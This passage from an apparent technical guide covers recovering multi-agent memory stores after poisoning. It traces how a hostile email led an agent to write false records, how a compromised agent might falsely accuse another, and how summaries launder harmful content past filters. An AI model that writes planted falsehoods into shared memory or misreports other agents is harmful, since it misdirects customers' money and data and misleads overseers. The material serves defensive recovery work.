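Revocation also has to reach the permissions a session has passed to helpers. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes a scheme in which a helper's permissions expire within a fixed time after its parent agent stops running. Another scheme in the survey limits a permission by number of operations instead of time, so a token for 20 operations allows at most 20 changes, however fast the agent works.

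### From discovery to readmission

The firm discovers the problem when an employee calls a customer about his new address and learns that he never moved. It then takes these steps:

1. It makes the store refuse the session's writes. Stopping the model isn't enough, because some of its requests may still be waiting in a queue.
2. It revokes the session's key and every capability that the session has handed to other agents.
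3. It searches for everything the session wrote and finds the 40 items.
4. It follows the derivation records from those items and finds Research's five notes and two tasks that the Planner created from them.
5. It quarantines all 47 items. Investigators can still read them, but agents can't retrieve them.
6. It restores the previous addresses and owners, unless somebody has since confirmed a newer value. A fresh Intake session rereads the emails from those two days, without the hostile one, and Research rewrites its notes from clean sources.
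7. It readmits Intake with a new key and an empty context. At first, a person approves every write, and the firm starts a new count of failures.

Sometimes the firm knows that a record is false but not which agent is responsible. Jing and colleagues point out that this makes containment difficult. Until the firm identifies the agent, it can freeze the whole partition that holds the record.

| What the session caused | How the firm finds it | What the firm can do |
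| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 items from Intake | Search by author | Quarantine, then restore or reprocess |
| Five notes from Research | Derivation records | Quarantine, then rewrite from clean sources |
| Two tasks from the Planner | Derivation records | Cancel any unfinished work |
| A refund of 260 euros and a letter | Logs that link each action to its task | Compensate, but not undo |

A search by author finds 40 of the 47 items, or 85%, but misses every item that led directly to harm outside the store. Research's notes list Research as the author, so a search for Intake doesn't return them. A search for Research would return all its notes, most of which are sound.

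The Planner made the refund payable to Nowak because one note listed Nowak, who is also a customer, as the new owner of another customer's business. The payment went through because the mediator found the amount correct and Nowak's account confirmed, and 260 euros was too little to require an employee's approval. The firm can ask for the money back, but either way it owes 260 euros to the customer who was due the refund. An employee also sent a statement of account to a false address in the other note. A stranger opened that letter, and repairing the store cannot undo the disclosure.

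### Deciding which derived items to keep

An item that draws on a false record isn't necessarily false. One of Research's five notes might also cite the official company register, which names the same owner. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built a repair method that takes this into account. If $F$ is the set of faulty items, $\text{Reach}(F)$ everything that depends on them according to the records, and $S$ the items with independent support, the suspect set is

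$$F \cup (\text{Reach}(F) \setminus S)$$

The method deletes the faulty items, quarantines suspect memories derived from them and repeats only the steps that the final answer depends on. It doesn't treat an item as suspect merely because an agent wrote it after the faulty ones.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated failures in shopping, travel and customer support. After the repair, the agent gave the right answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. The new method also kept all the sound memories and needed 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the agent used the repaired store again, the error came back at a rate of 26.6%, compared with 12.1% when the language model chose the repairs. A correct answer right after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the store is clean.

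Two of the method's rules may let errors survive. The first keeps a whole plan or claim if it has one sound source, even when that source supports only half of it. If the register confirms the owner named in Research's note, a false address that came from Intake stays in the note too. The second rule quarantines a derived memory only if it repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or status. A planted rule like "longstanding customers don't need a phone call" may contain no such detail, so memories derived from it could escape quarantine.

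Wang and colleagues identified the faulty memories for the method and gave it complete derivation records, so finding the original false items is a separate problem. Missing links in those records would cause the method to overlook some of the damage, and spurious links would cause it to treat good items as faulty.

The records can also be too broad. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that counts everything the model could see while writing a memory as a source of that memory. When researchers deleted 1% of the turns in ten long conversations, LinEra erased 73.0% of the memories if the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% if it had summarised four turns at a time. A memory with four sources should lose at least one of them with probability

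$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$$

which is close to the measured figure. A loss of 73% is what one would expect if each memory depended on about 130 turns. With whole-session summaries, the deletion also halved the system's score on questions about the conversations, from 27.8 to 13.8. Research should therefore work in small batches and start each one with a fresh context, so that one bad address doesn't make a whole day's notes suspect.

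### Copies that survive deletion

After the firm deletes the 40 items from the store, an agent that has already read a false owner still has it in its context and may write it back. Plans and cached model state can also contain the false data, so the firm should end every session that has read a quarantined item and start new ones from the repaired store.

Summaries can carry the influence of a bad item without repeating its wording or naming its author. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls this memory laundering. In its experiments, a model condensed an abusive message into a summary that a toxicity filter rated as safe. Agents that read such summaries still gave more hostile replies than agents in otherwise identical runs that started from a neutral message. Rescanning the store with the same filter after an attack would miss these summaries.

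Later records also repeat the error. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which agents distilled their experience into reusable skills and then derived new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them restored more, but not all of it. Existing memory systems rarely carry a change through to the entries that depend on it. In a benchmark that Ding and colleagues cite, systems did this correctly in only 3% of cases.

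### Going back to a snapshot

The firm could avoid this tracing by restoring the snapshot from before the attack. Whole-store rollback doesn't need derivation records, so it may be the only option if those records are missing or the attacker has forged them. But if the agents wrote 600 items in those two days, the firm would lose 553 good items along with the 47 suspect ones.

A snapshot also contains data that the firm has since deleted and permissions that it has withdrawn. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback as

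$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0}))$$

$M_{t_0}$ is the store at the time of the snapshot, $L$ is the part that agents can use, and $P_t$ applies today's deletions and access rules to it. If a customer asked the firm yesterday to erase her data, restoring last week's snapshot must not bring it back.

Rollback can cause new damage outside the store. After a restore, an agent may repeat its work and phrase a request slightly differently, so that the receiving system treats it as new. Ding and colleagues warn that this can duplicate a payment or revive a permission that the agent has already used up. The firm should therefore keep its record of spent capabilities and completed payments outside the part of the store that it rolls back. If the restored Planner posts refund 212 again, the payment program can then find the earlier payment in that record.

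Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer a way to roll back, and none reports how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The tests that Wang and colleagues published two months later cover only the agents' own records.

### Is a little contamination safe?

Some false items will escape any repair, so it would help to know how many the store can tolerate. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) reports finding no safe threshold, but the study covered only a bias in style, not false facts. For each task, an evaluator that preferred long answers picked one of four candidates, and the system stored the winner. A later agent retrieved these answers, and Liu measured how far its behavior moved from that of an agent with unbiased memories. With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 1.2 when 20% of the stored answers were biased and 9.7 when all of them were.

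Liu tested no contamination level below 20%, so the experiment doesn't show whether 1% or 5% would have been harmless. The paper gives no margin of error for the distance of 1.2, and because a distance can't be negative, random variation alone could produce a small positive value.

The effect also did not appear in two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Liu ran Sonnet with only one random seed. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The abstract still lists a large effect for this bias, based on an earlier run that Liu could not replicate.

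For the firm's most sensitive data, the overall share of bad records hardly matters, because one false account number in a store of 10,000 correct ones still sends a customer's refund to the wrong person.

### Stores that fill with an agent's own errors

A store can also become unreliable without an attacker. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe agents that serve several people from one store, where information valid for one user can produce a wrong result for another. For example, if Intake records one customer's special payment terms as a general rule, it will misinform other customers about theirs.

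In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent keeps reading its own answers. They asked a model 150 times for the same figure about an invented company. In the main test, the store began with ten records, nine of which had one digit wrong. Before each answer, the model read eight records chosen at random, and the system then added the answer to the store as a new record. Nobody planted anything after the start, and no records were removed.

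In 220 runs with five models, 39 stores ended mostly true, 173 ended with more than half of their records false, and only eight fell in between. The more false records a model read, the more likely it was to repeat the false figure, and each repetition added another false record to the store for it to read later. This happened with stronger models too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

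Early correction helped most. In a smaller test with 15 runs per condition, 47% of the stores ended mostly false. When Chen and colleagues guaranteed that a fixed number of the new records would be true, the rate fell to 40% if those records came at the end, 33% if they were spread evenly and 20% if they came first. A larger test ranked the three timings the same way. A true record changes the false share more while the store is small. Adding one to the original ten records lowers the share from 90% to 82%, but adding one to 150 records, 135 of them false, lowers it only to 89%.

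A filter that admitted only records agreeing with the majority made things worse. Once most of the store was false, the filter rejected the true figure, and the stores ended up 99.3% false with every model. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that filters for relevance, novelty or recency can't help either, since a false fact can be relevant, novel and recent. It recommends checking whether the source text supports the new fact. The firm can do this by comparing a record with the original email or register entry, although that catches only copying errors, not lies in the email itself.

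Labels showing where each record came from also had no effect on the models unless the labels were a good guide to which records were true. The firm still needs these labels to find and remove bad records, but it shouldn't expect them to make agents more careful.

These results apply best to the firm's research notes, which are also kept in an append-only log. The exact rates won't carry over, because most real stores retrieve records by similarity. When Chen and colleagues did this instead of retrieving records at random, the share of stores that went bad changed by 50 percentage points in one setting. Quarantine should also improve the odds, since it keeps agents from retrieving false records while leaving them in the log.

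### When to cut an agent off

Some evidence justifies cutting off a session at once, such as an attempt to use another agent's key or to bypass the mediator when writing. A sudden rise in writes is much weaker evidence. Suppose one Intake session in a thousand is compromised, and an alarm catches 90% of these but also goes off for 2% of healthy sessions. Among 1,000 sessions, the firm can expect 0.9 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so a flagged session has only a 4.3% chance of being compromised.

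Whether that is enough depends on what the response costs. If isolating a healthy agent costs $B$ and isolating a compromised one prevents a loss of $H$, the firm should act when the probability of compromise exceeds

$$\frac{B}{B+H}$$

With a possible loss of 2,000 euros, holding one session's writes for an hour at a cost of 50 euros makes sense above 2.4%. Shutting down Intake for a day at a cost of 1,000 euros makes sense only above 33%. At 4.3%, the firm should hold the session's writes while somebody looks at them and leave the other sessions running. (These costs are invented, like the alarm's error rates.)

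An attacker can also set off alarms on purpose. A fraudster who sends a hundred emails full of obvious attack text might get every Intake session cut off. Real customers then get no response, and an employee under pressure may turn to the emergency route, which bypasses the mediator. A compromised agent could also falsely report that Research is compromised. If the firm believes the report and cuts Research off, no other agent is left to contradict the compromised agent's false entries.

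The firm should therefore cut off an agent based on the store's own logs and on facts that people have confirmed, never on another agent's accusation alone. It should cut off single sessions before whole roles, and queue incoming emails so that a false alarm delays work without losing it.

The attacker can also exploit the repair. He could plant an obviously hostile item, get many summaries to draw on it, and wait for the firm to find it. If the firm's records are as broad as LinEra's whole-session summaries, it might then quarantine most of its store. Small batches and a check for independent support limit this damage too.

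### Three drills

The firm can rehearse the repair on a copy of the store with a test account at the bank.

1. **Trace a planted error.** One employee uses Intake's key to enter a false address for an invented customer, lets the agents work for two days and keeps a list of everything that came from it. A colleague who hasn't seen the list carries out the repair. The firm counts the derived items he missed and the good ones he quarantined, then has the agents repeat the same tasks to see whether the error returns.
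2. **Cut off a healthy agent.** In the middle of a working day, the firm revokes a session that has passed capabilities to two helpers. It counts the writes that the store still accepts from all three and checks that other sessions keep working and no email gets lost. The drill also gives a realistic figure for $B$.
3. **Restore an old snapshot.** After taking a snapshot, the firm erases one customer's data, withdraws a permission and pays a test refund. It then restores the snapshot and lets the agents resume. The data must stay erased, the permission must stay withdrawn, and the bank must not receive a second payment.

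Many existing memory systems would probably fail parts of these drills. Ding and colleagues ran a pilot with nine simulated histories that included restarts, deletion requests, withdrawn permissions and poisoned tool results. The systems had 15 duties, such as recording a deletion or logging a rollback. A reference program written to follow the test's rules met all 15, while three systems that stored the full text of events met seven and a local installation of Mem0, a memory product that extracts facts from text, met three. The full-text systems recorded every event but had no separate field for the permissions currently in force or for actions that someone might have to reverse. The main comparison used one small model to read the stores. When they gave the full history to larger models, the largest did no better.
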